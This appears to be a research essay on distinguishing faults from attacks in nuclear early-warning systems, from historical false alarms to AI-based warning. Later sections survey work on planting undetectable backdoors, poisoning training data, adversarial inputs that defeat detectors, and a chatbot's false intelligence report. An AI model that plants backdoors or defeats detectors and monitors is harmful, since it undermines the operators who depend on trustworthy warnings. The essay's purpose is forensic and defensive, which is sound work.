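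The three radars failed together from a common cause, interference from the sun, which was low in the sky and in view of all three sites. The Greenland radar was particularly well aligned with it. Simultaneous failures at such distant sites look like a coordinated attack.

NORAD could work this out because it had recently acquired its own solar forecasters. Their centre opened in late 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and later moved into Cheyenne Mountain. Astronomy Now's *Solar storm of 1967 nearly took US to brink of war* (2016) reports that on 23 May, observatories in New Mexico and Colorado saw a flare in visible light and another in Massachusetts detected unprecedented radio emissions. The forecasters used such observations to convince senior officers that the sun was the likely cause.

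This was good evidence because it came from outside the warning system. Soviet jamming could have caused the radar noise but not a solar flare. The solar explanation could also be tested, because a flare, unlike jamming, could be followed by a magnetic storm. The forecasters issued a bulletin that day predicting a worldwide storm within 36 to 48 hours, and the first disturbance arrived after about 40. People as far south as New Mexico saw an aurora. That confirmation came much too late for the bomber crews, who had to rely on the forecasters' first judgement.

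It is unclear how quickly the forecasters persuaded NORAD. The University of Colorado Boulder overstates the evidence when it says that their information arrived "just in time" and that the United States avoided a potential nuclear exchange. Knipp and colleagues found that bombers were in position to take off, but an order to take off would still have been a long way from an order to attack. They also relied partly on memorial tributes to the colonel who had led the forecasters, and several of them were retired Air Force officers describing their own service's success. Their more convincing concern is that the storm was disrupting radio, so bombers might have been difficult to recall once in the air.

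The same confusion had happened in the Second World War, when apparent enemy jamming of early radars turned out to be solar noise. The sun can also produce false targets. After a flare on 15 July 2002, a NORAD radar site reported "multiple inbounds" that did not exist.

#### The blinded satellites of 1975

On 18 October 1975, an American warning satellite over the Indian Ocean picked up intense infrared light from the western Soviet Union. That December, Aviation Week (1975) reported that the Soviets might be testing lasers to blind such satellites. According to the report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Blinding Satellites* (2004), the light was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as a missile launch or a natural source such as a forest fire. The report mentioned five such incidents, at least one lasting more than four hours. In November, two other satellites had similar trouble with their infrared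 horizon sensors while passing over the Soviet Union.

By 23 December, about nine weeks after the first incident, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld had told reporters that the laser story was wrong. He declined to say how anyone had established this, according to NASA's *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1975* (2023), a chronology of the year's events in space. Shortly afterwards the Pentagon released background material blaming breaks in Soviet gas pipelines. In early January, *Aviation Week* reported that the Pentagon was still investigating.

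A burning pipeline fits the public facts fairly well. It can burn for hours, longer than a powerful laser of the 1970s could easily have run, and a large enough gas fire could outshine a rocket. But the evidence behind the official explanation has not been made public. Measuring the colour of the light would have been a good test, since a laser concentrates its energy in a very narrow band of wavelengths and a fire spreads it widely. Rumsfeld also said at the time that the Soviets had not violated any arms control agreement, so the government had a diplomatic reason to prefer the fire explanation.

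By 1984 most people accepted the pipeline explanation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow*. Officials attributed later blindings, including one in 1982, to reflected sunlight.

The wider suspicion lasted much longer. The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop* recounts that the CIA ordered a telescope to detect laser beams aimed at satellites and measure their characteristics. In a 1977 test in Florida, it detected a laser that the Americans had pointed at one of their own satellites. The CIA then installed it on a mountain in Iran, but abandoned the site during the revolution before the telescope became operational. In any case, it was meant to watch for lasers aimed at satellites in low orbit, and the satellite blinded in October 1975 was 22,300 miles up. Another article in The Space Review links the 1975 incidents to at least one classified study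 of how vulnerable American satellites were.

In 1989, American officials visited the Soviet laser site that had worried them most and found a fairly weak device. The visit showed that earlier intelligence had exaggerated the threat, but it could not show what had happened on a particular day in 1975. In 1995, the Pentagon was still experimenting with ways to detect a laser attack on its satellites, according to Laser Focus World's *Pentagon seeks to detect laser attacks on satellites*.

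#### The missing missiles of 2010

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for nearly an hour. The failure was in the system that controls missiles, not the one that warns of them, but it raised the same question of whether the cause was a malfunction or deliberate interference. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later wrote in the *New York Times* that officials had thought hackers might be responsible.

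The Air Force traced the failure to a badly seated circuit card in an underground computer. Within days, officials told reporters that it was an equipment problem and that similar failures had occurred at other missile bases more than ten years earlier. Both facts were useful evidence, because engineers could examine the card and correct the problem, and the earlier failures showed that this equipment could fail this way without an intruder.

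By Blair's account, President Obama then ordered a wider search, which found weaknesses that an intruder could have exploited. The loose card explained the October failure, but finding it did not show whether hackers could have caused a similar one. Investigators who stop as soon as they find a broken part will miss such weaknesses.

In all three cases, officials feared that somebody had blinded or cut off their equipment. Nobody thought that an enemy had put imaginary missiles on the screens, so we can learn little from these cases about how well crews would recognise a faked attack. The time needed to rule out a hostile cause varied widely. In 1967 NORAD had an observatory's report and could decide while the bombers waited, whereas in 1975 the Pentagon needed weeks and never published its reasons.

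### What other industries have learned

Operators of power stations, factories and water systems face a milder form of the same problem. When they see a wrong reading, they must decide whether to repair a sensor or look for an intruder. Most of the research on separating faults from attacks comes from these settings because there is more opportunity to experiment in them.

#### False readings in a reactor

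*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a small research reactor at Purdue University and aims to recognise attacks in which someone replaces current readings with genuine older ones. These attacks are difficult to spot because the older readings were accurate when they were recorded, and common statistical checks can miss them.

Their method has four steps:

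1. A neural network learns from normal operation how eight of the reactor's signals vary together, and predicts what each should show next.
2. The software compares the predictions with the actual readings and raises an alarm when the gap grows too large.
3. A technique called SHAP estimates how much each signal contributed to the alarm.
4. A set of rules uses those contributions, and the usual relationships between signals, to judge whether the cause is false data or an ordinary anomaly, and which signals are false.

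The system detected false data with more than 93% accuracy and raised false alarms less than 1% of the time. It could also distinguish false data from expected process anomalies and identify the falsified signals.

These are good results, but the attacks were staged. Dahm and colleagues acknowledge that realistic examples of attacks on reactors are extremely hard to collect, because such attacks are rare and can take many forms, so they trained the network only on normal data. The network doesn't need to have seen an attack before to detect one, but its accuracy was measured on fakes that the researchers thought of. A real attacker might do something else, and might study the detector first.

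The method flags large departures from normal, which in a reactor are a sign that something is wrong with the plant or its data. A more basic difficulty with applying it to nuclear warning is that a real attack is also a huge departure from normal, so a network trained on decades of peacetime data would flag real and faked attacks alike.

Reactor operators can also tolerate small deceptions. Dahm and colleagues point out that false readings very close to the true ones are undetectable but harmless, so a detector only has to react once the false data are far enough from the truth to notice and before they are far enough to cause damage. They recognise that this margin disappears when somebody fakes an emergency shutdown, because the readings jump at once. Faked missiles would be similar, because the first false launch on the screen could already set off precautions.

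The error rate would matter too. NORAD held 3,294 routine missile display conferences in 1983. If a detector wrongly labelled 1% of such events as fakes, it would accuse somebody of tampering about 33 times a year. Suppose that one odd reading in 1,000 really were a fake, and that the detector caught 93% of fakes. Only about one in twelve of its accusations would then be correct. (This is a rough comparison, because a stretch of reactor data is not the same thing as a conference.)

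Checking whether signals fit together physically is still useful when someone may be faking the data. A missile that a satellite detects leaving Montana or Siberia should climb into a radar's view at a predictable time and place. A fault is unlikely to produce that match by chance, and a deceiver would have to work to fake it.

Reactor engineers can also detect replayed recordings by adding a small, known disturbance to the process and checking whether the readings respond, though this makes the reactor slightly harder to control. Warning crews can only partly copy this check. They cannot disturb an enemy missile in this way, but their radars constantly track satellites whose orbits are already known. If those satellites failed to appear on schedule, the crew would have reason to doubt the feed, whatever it showed about missiles.

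#### Asking experts about floodgates

Another approach is to consider the circumstances as well as the readings, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of causes and effects that attaches a probability to each link and uses Bayes' rule to combine them. *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* describes a method that Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues developed for getting these probabilities from experts.

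The researchers built such a network for a Dutch floodgate whose sensor reports the wrong water level. It uses some facts that are true before anything goes wrong. Easy access to the sensor makes an attack more likely, while poor maintenance or exposure to bad weather makes a failure more likely. It also uses the results of tests made afterwards. If the sensor gives correct readings after cleaning, the problem was probably dirt. If a second sensor also gives wrong readings, that points towards an attack, since two sensors are less likely to fail in the same way by accident.

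With eight such circumstances, each either true or false, the experts would have had to judge 256 combinations. To make the job manageable, the researchers assumed that each circumstance acts separately, which left only nine numbers to estimate. This assumption could miss combinations that matter, such as an intruder taking advantage of maintenance work.

Ten experts supplied the probabilities. The water authorities knew of few or no attacks on their systems, and they would not share what data they had. The researchers therefore demonstrated the network on two invented scenarios, one that looked like a failure and one that looked like an attack. It gave the expected answer in both. These results show that the network reflects the experts' beliefs, but nobody knows how often those beliefs are right.

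Nuclear warning could use the same structure, with some of the entries drawn from the American record. Engineers were testing software in November 1979, a radar and a satellite system in March 1980, and a suspected fault on 6 June 1980. A test in progress is therefore strong evidence for an innocent cause, though a deceiver who knew the schedule might choose to act during a test.

The second-sensor test would be less reliable for missile warning than for a floodgate, where replacing the sensor leaves little else to go wrong. Two warning systems can share software, communication links or a view of the sun, so matching errors may be accidental, as they were in 1967. A better test would be to switch to equipment with different hardware and software and see whether the false missiles kept appearing. If they did, the cause might still be a fault earlier in the data path.

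#### Satellite navigation

Researchers have far more real deception to study in satellite navigation. Aircraft and ships near war zones regularly receive false positions from transmitters that imitate navigation satellites. Receivers can check for signals that are too strong, come from the wrong direction or disagree with the vehicle's own motion sensors. Researchers can test detection methods on recorded signals and, increasingly, on real incidents.

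Natural interference is a problem here too. Knipp and colleagues report that a solar burst in December 2006 was strong enough to disrupt GPS receivers. At the frequency concerned, it was about twelve times as strong as the 1967 burst.

The main advantage of navigation is that someone can usually establish the true position. A receiver fixed to a building has a known position, so any other position it reports is false. An aircraft's crew can compare the reading with radar or a landmark. Engineers can then count how often a detector was right. A warning centre can similarly check its equipment against known satellites, but it has no set of past nuclear attacks, real or faked, to test its judgement against.

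Exercises are the closest substitute. War on the Rocks recommends that a Red Team, a group that plays the enemy, stage cyber-attacks, misleading information and a simulated surprise strike, together or in phases, with little time for crews to react. This would at least give crews practice with Hart and Goldwater's problem of a real attack that follows false data, and it would produce records with known right answers. But like the staged attacks on the reactor, the exercises would include only deceptions the Red Team had thought of.

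## Do learned systems make a warning error harder to trace?

Engineers traced the false missile warnings of June 1980 to a 46-cent chip, which they could replace. A learned system, meaning software trained on data rather than programmed with hand-written rules, may give a false warning without any faulty part to find. It could label a sunlit cloud as a missile even when all its computers are working and every number in the model is exactly as the developers left it.

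But learned systems also have an advantage over the old equipment, because engineers can rerun the same software on the same data as often as they like. NORAD's engineers tried for four months to reproduce the fault of November 1979 and failed. The disagreement is mostly about how much this advantage helps.

### What is in use, and what is only planned

The American warning system is semi-automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that computers help detect and track possible launches, while human operators interpret the results. That doesn't make it a learned system, because computers can do this work with hand-written rules, as they did in the 1980s.

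The clearest public example of machine learning for this job is software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. It is meant to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile. Agahi describes the software only as work in progress, so this example isn't evidence that warning crews now rely on such software.

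Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon was still seeking more AI in September 2026 to reduce the confusion of missile defence. According to Agahi, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. These are only plans, and missile defence software would not necessarily be used in the system that warns of a nuclear attack.

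The sensors are changing too. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites. *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (Griffith, 2026) reports that SciTec, a subsidiary of Firefly Aerospace, has added infrared data from high-orbit satellites to FORGE, a Space Force warning system that combines several sensors. Neither change shows that the Space Force uses machine learning for warning, since ordinary software can combine sensors. But both would matter to a learned system, because a model trained on one set of sensors may behave differently with another.

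China's interest in using AI for missile warning is easier to document than its actual use of it. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a Jamestown Foundation article, Richter and Tom (2026) examined Chinese technical papers and military writings. Researchers at a missile test complex in Xinjiang had worked on fusing data from several sensors to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Other researchers linked to the Chinese military had tried AI models that combine several sensors' data on a missile's characteristics into one result. Several Chinese analysts also hoped that AI would help separate real alarms from false ones and leave more time for decisions.

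Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology requirement, a rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, although it has the radars and infrared satellites for one. They admit that outsiders can't judge this with high confidence. Their evidence is mostly published research, and militaries don't adopt everything their researchers publish. A military that did have such a rule might also keep it secret.

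Some of the same literature deals with error attribution. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy studied the radiation from objects that cause false alarms in infrared satellites, so that later technology could identify the source. This is some evidence that the military cares about more than speed.

AI could also affect a warning without being part of the warning system. It already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and other work around nuclear forces, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). The organisation wants governments to find out where and how they are using AI.

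### One wrong answer, four possible causes

Suppose a learned system reports a 97% probability that an object is a missile, and the object turns out to be a cloud in sunlight. At least four things could have gone wrong:

- **Distribution shift:** the data differed from anything in training, perhaps because of a new satellite or an unusual angle of the sun.
- **Mislabelled training data:** somebody had marked reflections as missiles in the examples the model learned from.
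- **A planted backdoor:** somebody had arranged in advance for a hidden pattern in the data to produce a chosen answer.
- **A manipulated input:** somebody had altered the data on its way to the model so that the model would misread it.

All four causes can produce the same 97% confidence. The likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, so that figure doesn't help the crew tell them apart. The first two causes are innocent and the last two are hostile, unless the wrong labels were also deliberate, so the crew would not know whether to distrust one program or look for an intruder.

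Distribution shift is probably the hardest problem to avoid, because no country has recordings of a nuclear attack. Developers would have to train a warning model on test launches, space launches and simulations, so a real attack would fall outside the training data.

Shift can also affect supposedly identical models differently. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. In one experiment, models trained to detect eye disease in photographs performed similarly on ordinary test images but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data. Ordinary tests would not have revealed which models would do worse on the new camera. If a warning model failed in this way after a change of satellite,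 the failure would be partly due to the new satellite and partly due to chance in the model's training.

A model can also work as intended and still produce an error because its data are out of date. On 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Agahi writes that it killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three senators later cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on old geographical data. The article notes that the senators' material doesn't independently establish this. If the reports are correct, investigators who examined only the model could have found it working as its developers intended.

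The Soviet alarm of 1983 shows that hand-written software can also fail on unfamiliar data. But programmers could rewrite the specific part that was supposed to filter out sunlight. In a learned system, the response to sunlight may be spread over the whole model. Engineers can retrain the model with more examples of sunlight, but then they have to check that retraining has not made it worse at detecting real missiles.

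#### When one score hides a disagreement

Fusing several sensors into one score also hides the separate pieces of evidence behind it. The three grounds on which American crews rejected the false data of June 1980 all depended on seeing such evidence separately.

Suppose the software multiplies the likelihood ratios of two independent sensors (the figures are invented). On Monday the satellite's signal is 1,000 times as probable in an attack as in a false alarm, but the radar detects nothing, which is 10 times as probable in a false alarm as in an attack. The combined ratio is 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100. On Tuesday both sensors detect something, and each signal is 10 times as probable in an attack as in a false alarm. The combined ratio is again 100, from 10 × 10.

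With a prior of 1%, the display shows about 50% on both days. But Monday's readings, a bright signal with nothing on radar, look like sunlight on a cloud, while Tuesday's are two weak signs that agree. An officer who saw only the score would not know that Monday's sensors had disagreed, and would miss the reason to ask different questions on the two days.

Richter and Tom make the same point about the Chinese research. A fused verdict makes it harder to trace a detection back to a particular kind of sensor, and operators under time pressure may prefer one confident verdict to comparing two systems. They also acknowledge that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails, and can be faster.

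One proposed solution is to keep a separate assessment for each type of sensor. A learned system could then display both readings and reveal any disagreement between them. Hiding a disagreement is therefore a fault of the design, not of machine learning, since hand-written software that showed only a combined score would hide it too. Separate models are only a partial safeguard, because a common-cause failure could still occur if the same contractor trained both on the same wrong labels and they made the same mistake.

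### Running the error again

The best argument that learned systems are not harder to trace is that engineers can reproduce the error. A trained model that no longer changes is a fixed calculation, so engineers who have its exact version and the exact data it received can run it again and get the same 97%.

Engineers can then change one input at a time, such as by removing the radar data, dimming the satellite's signal or changing the sun's position, and repeat this thousands of times without touching the live system. If the score stays at 97% without the radar data but falls to 3% without one bright patch in the satellite image, they know the patch produced the error. They can also feed in each sensor's data separately, which makes a fused score less of a problem afterwards.

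Investigators of the older alarms could not replay them exactly. Even when NORAD's engineers reproduced the fault of June 1980, they set off another alert. People who worry that AI will make errors untraceable sometimes forget how badly investigators did without exact replay.

Repeating an error does not explain it, though. All four causes would survive an exact replay, so engineers would need further tests to separate them:

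| Cause | Similar recordings, same model | Same recording, a model trained separately on checked data |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Errors recur wherever the unfamiliar conditions do | Error may recur unless the new training data cover those conditions |
| Mislabelled training data | Errors recur on the kinds of object that had wrong labels | Error should disappear |
| Planted backdoor | Error disappears without the hidden pattern | Error should disappear |
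| Manipulated input | Error disappears without the manipulation | Error may recur, because altered data that fool one model often fool others |

These are tendencies, and the rows overlap. A rare alignment of sun and cloud might produce an error that no similar recording reproduces, which would look like tampering. If somebody faked a missile so well that the data resembled a real one, both models would classify the data as a missile without either being faulty, and engineers would have to look for the deception in the sensors or links.

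#### What an exact replay depends on

The argument from replay holds only if the model has not changed since the error. If it kept learning during use, or the contractor updated it, the engineers would be testing a different model. They would also need all the data the system had received, including data from before the error if it tracks objects over time, because its output at one moment may depend on the previous several minutes.

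Even a model that is no longer being updated may give different outputs for the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which a large language model received the same request 1,000 times, with the setting that normally adds randomness turned off. The model produced 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and then began to diverge.

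The cause was rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The server grouped requests differently depending on how many other people were using it, which changed the order. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the grouping made no difference, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Results from a small program that classifies radar tracks on its own computer should be much easier to reproduce than those from a chatbot on a shared server. But the experiment shows that engineers have to build in exact replay, which slows the program down. If they don't, investigators may be unable to reproduce an error that depended on how busy the computer was.

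Replay also starts from the recorded data, so it can't show whether those data were true. Replaying a perfect recording of a false satellite signal would produce the same wrong answer every time.

Agahi suggests that AI could instead help by spotting unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a faulty sensor. That would be useful, but as far as anyone knows, none of the best-known false alarms of 1979 to 1983 began with a broken sensor.

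### Telling a doctored input from an honest mistake

Researchers have tested whether software can detect adversarial inputs, which are data altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. In an early study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors on image classifiers. All ten failed once the person altering the images knew how the detector worked and took it into account.

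Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that unlimited computing time would be enough to turn a detector that is reliable against alterations up to a certain size into a classifier that resists alterations half that size. Researchers have found such classifiers very difficult to build, so a detector that seems to work extremely well has probably not been tested rigorously enough. Tramèr checked 13 published detectors, and the results claimed for 11 of them implied a classifier far better than any then known.

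More recent work on language models found the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence had a success rate above 90% against most of the 12.

These experiments mainly concern defence, whereas an investigator already knows that the model was wrong and wants to know why. Replay helps, because the investigator can spend weeks on one recording. But researchers typically test whether a detector can tell altered data from ordinary data in general, and the investigator has the harder task of telling altered data from ordinary data that the model misread.

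A model can make bad errors on data that nobody has tampered with. Hendrycks, Zhao, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that one image classifier had got wrong. A second, widely used classifier got only about 2% of them right. A strange and confident error is therefore weak evidence of tampering, although this result doesn't show that such errors are common, because the researchers chose the photographs for their difficulty.

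Later models did much better on the same photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues, 2021) reported about 77% accuracy for a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Larger and more varied training data can therefore remove many natural errors. This approach is hard to apply to missile warning because there are far fewer recordings of missile launches to train on.

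A detector may contribute little to attribution, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose it flags 95% of crude tampering, 10% of tampering by somebody who has studied the detector, and 5% of natural errors. If it raises no flag, the odds of crude tampering against natural error fall by a factor of 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05). The odds of skilled tampering against natural error fall by a factor of only about 1.06 (0.95 ÷ 0.90), so the lack of a flag barely helps to rule out the opponents who would worry a warning centre most. A flag would double the odds of skilled tampering against natural error, which is a reason to keep investigating but not to accuse anyone.

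### Tracing an error back to the training data

Investigators have done better at finding bad training data, at least in the laboratory. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji, Zheng and colleagues (2022) studied a model that made a mistake because someone had planted misleading examples in its training data. They had access to the model, all its training data and a record of the mistake.

Their method works by elimination. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model, then tests what happens when the model "unlearns" a group. If the mistake doesn't depend on that group, the software discards the group. It then divides the remaining examples into smaller groups and repeats the test until only the examples responsible for the mistake are left.

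The researchers tested this method against six kinds of poisoning in image recognition and malware detection. Across all six, more than 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found almost 97% of the poisoned examples. It also remained effective despite four attempts to mislead the investigation.

These results are impressive, and they have no parallel in the old warning systems. The equivalent would be identifying which of thousands of past maintenance visits had caused a fault. Once investigators have found the bad examples, they may also be able to trace them to the person or organisation that supplied them.

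But the method needs the complete training data, and a contractor may have discarded them, bought them from somebody else or refused to hand them over. The model may also have begun as a general-purpose one that another company trained on most of the internet. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to affect language models of very different sizes. For the largest, those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text. An investigator who had to search that much text would have a far harder job than Shan and colleagues did. (Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a model for classifying radar tracks would use a much smaller set of data.)

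Finding the bad examples doesn't settle whether someone mislabelled them on purpose. Wrong labels are common even when nobody means any harm. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets and estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in their test sets were wrong. If investigators found fifty reflections labelled as missiles, either a foreign agent or a tired contractor could be responsible. The labels alone might look the same in either case, so investigators would have to ask who had access, whether one person made all the errors, and whether people often make errors of that kind.

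### Backdoors that no test can find

The best theoretical argument on the other side comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest company hired to train a model could plant a backdoor that the customer has no practical way of finding.

One version of the proof uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, hidden in small changes to the data. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from a clean one. As long as the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing will find such an input.

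This limits the argument from replay. Engineers could probe the model a million times and see nothing wrong, because they would be searching at random for something cryptographers designed to be unguessable.

That version assumes that the customer can only enter data and see the answers. Somebody who could read the whole model might notice the part that checks signatures. A second version hides the backdoor even from someone who can read the model, but it applies to a simpler type of model, which uses randomly chosen features of the data. The dishonest company picks the "random" features in a special way, and even a customer with the complete model and all its training data can't feasibly distinguish them from truly random ones. This guarantee holds only if a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve, as cryptographers believe it is.

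Kalavasis, Karbasi, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) extended the result to deeper networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their method requires the network to be obfuscated first, meaning scrambled so that its workings are unreadable but its behaviour is unchanged. A defence ministry could protect itself from this kind of backdoor by refusing obfuscated models.

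The proofs show only that some backdoors are undetectable, and a careless intruder might use one that is easy to find. The proofs also mainly concern inspecting a model before any incident. After a false alarm, investigators would have the data that triggered it, which a customer testing a new model lacks. They could replay those data, alter them slightly and see the error disappear.

That still might not prove that there was a backdoor, because models without backdoors can also fail on slightly altered data. For the signature version, reading the whole model could settle the matter, since the model would contain a check that no honest developer had a reason to include. For the version that hides in the random features, the proof suggests that reading the model would not help. The investigators might then know that somebody had altered the data without learning whether the company that built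 the model was involved.

Defending against a backdoor may be easier than finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and colleagues, 2024) shows how to neutralise certain backdoors without detecting them. In the simplest case, the correct answer *f* is a linear function of the data *x*, with no constant term. The user picks a random *r*, queries the model for *f(x + r)* and *f(r)*, and subtracts the second answer from the first to get *f(x)*. The model receives only *x + r* and *r*, each of which looks random, so a hidden pattern in *x* does not reach it. This works as long as the model is right on nearly all random inputs.

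The method covers only problems with a fairly simple mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that recognising missiles is one of them. If it could be extended to missile recognition, it would protect a warning system, but the operators would still not know whether anyone had tampered with it. They could prevent an error from recurring without learning what caused it, as NORAD could by switching to a backup computer.

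Learned systems seem to make some parts of an investigation easier and others harder. Finding which data produced a false alarm should be easier than in 1979, if the model is frozen and its inputs survive. Explaining why the model responded as it did is harder than finding a bad chip. Proving that a person intended the error was always difficult, and a backdoor makes it more so because somebody may have planted it years earlier, at a company that has since closed. The government's decisions about who trains the model and whether to keep the training data may matter more than any test it can run after the alarm.

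### A chatbot and a ship's cargo

No public case exists of a learned system causing a false nuclear warning. The closest recent episode happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, when an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints several paragraphs of their article, in which sources describe armed Americans preparing to board the ship while military aircraft were in the air.

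Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest retelling of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar data) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official report, and sent the report out.

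Officials found the mistake only shortly before the planned operation. They looked into how the analyst had produced the report and found that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military then called off the boarding, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

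The officials had traced the error to a particular step, which was enough to stop the operation. The public accounts don't explain why the chatbot made it. The chatbot could have misread the manifest, invented a connection, or found a document that was wrong. Someone could also have planted a false document for it to find, although there is no evidence of that. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and Ynet reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Either gap would make it hard for an outsider to reproduce the error.

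Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have full access to the case. Their letter, which IANS quotes, refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", a more cautious description than CNN's source gave. The letter and Ynet's account also differ on who sent out the report. The senators name Special Operations Command Pacific, while Ynet says that command supplied the original information.

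*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find which texts in a database led a chatbot to a false answer. Investigators of the ship episode could use a similar method only if they still had the databases as they stood that day or knew which documents the chatbot had retrieved.

The standard format did some of the same damage as a fused score because it removed the signs that a chatbot had made the identification, and officers were used to trusting reports that looked like this one. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that this happened under direct human supervision. That suggests having a person in the process is not enough protection, although people did catch the error once they checked what the finished document was based on.

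The episode is only an analogy for a warning system failure. No sensor had reported a missile, and an analyst had chosen to use a chatbot, which works very differently from a program that classifies radar tracks. Officials also had time to go back to the analyst's material. If they had not, the boarding party would probably have found out what was in the hold, though perhaps after a fight. A President deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles would have only minutes and could not send anyone to check.

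The NORAD rule that Blair described let strategic intelligence count as one of the two signs needed for a high-confidence assessment. If a similar rule is still in force, a chatbot's mistake in an intelligence report could supply one of those signs even if the warning network contained no learned system, and engineers who searched that network for the cause would not find it.

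## What would a record have to contain to establish the cause afterwards?

Investigators can test an explanation only against evidence that somebody kept. A warning system therefore needs a forensic log, a protected record from which they can reconstruct an event and test possible causes. The American investigations of 1979 and 1980 are a good guide to what the log should contain, because investigators repeatedly found gaps in the records.

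### Two investigations that stopped short

An Operations Review Board investigated the false attack warning of November 1979. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, likened it to the boards that investigate aircraft accidents. The board ran its last test on 14 February 1980 but never reproduced the failure or established whether a person or a computer had caused it.

In the report that Odom passed on within two weeks of the alarm, Brown told President Carter, without waiting for the board, that the possibility of a repeat "has been eliminated". His reason was a new rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The rule was sensible, but it would prevent a repeat only if an uncoordinated connection had caused the alarm, and the board never established that one had.

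Investigators did much better with the two leaks of test data in March 1980, naming a cause for each within two days. They knew what data the testers had fed in, and a general had monitored each test. But two memoranda from 7 March, kept in the same Joint Chiefs of Staff file, give different causes for the second leak. According to one, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. In the other, William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, wrote that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had ordered the wrong position. A recording of the spoken order would have shown which operator made the mistake.

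The investigation of June 1980 got further, but its conclusion was less firm than later accounts suggest. On 4 June, the fact sheet that Brzezinski forwarded gave the cause as undetermined. By 7 June, the U.S. Department of Defense had isolated the fault to the small computer that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages. In July, Brown reported that the suspect chip would not fail again when tested.

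Carter's surprise was understandable, because the error had recurred on 6 June when engineers restored the computers to their 3 June configuration. The Archive suggests that later attempts to reproduce it failed. That is common with intermittent faults, which may depend on temperature, vibration or a voltage that nobody measured at the time.

The chip, a 74175, stores four bits, enough for one decimal digit, so a single bad output could produce the stray 2s. Hart and Goldwater list four separate analyses that ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. The chip company Texas Instruments, a laboratory in Boulder, the contractor Ford Aerospace and the Air Force Academy's chemists each did one. Ford Aerospace still concluded that the chip had caused the June alarms.

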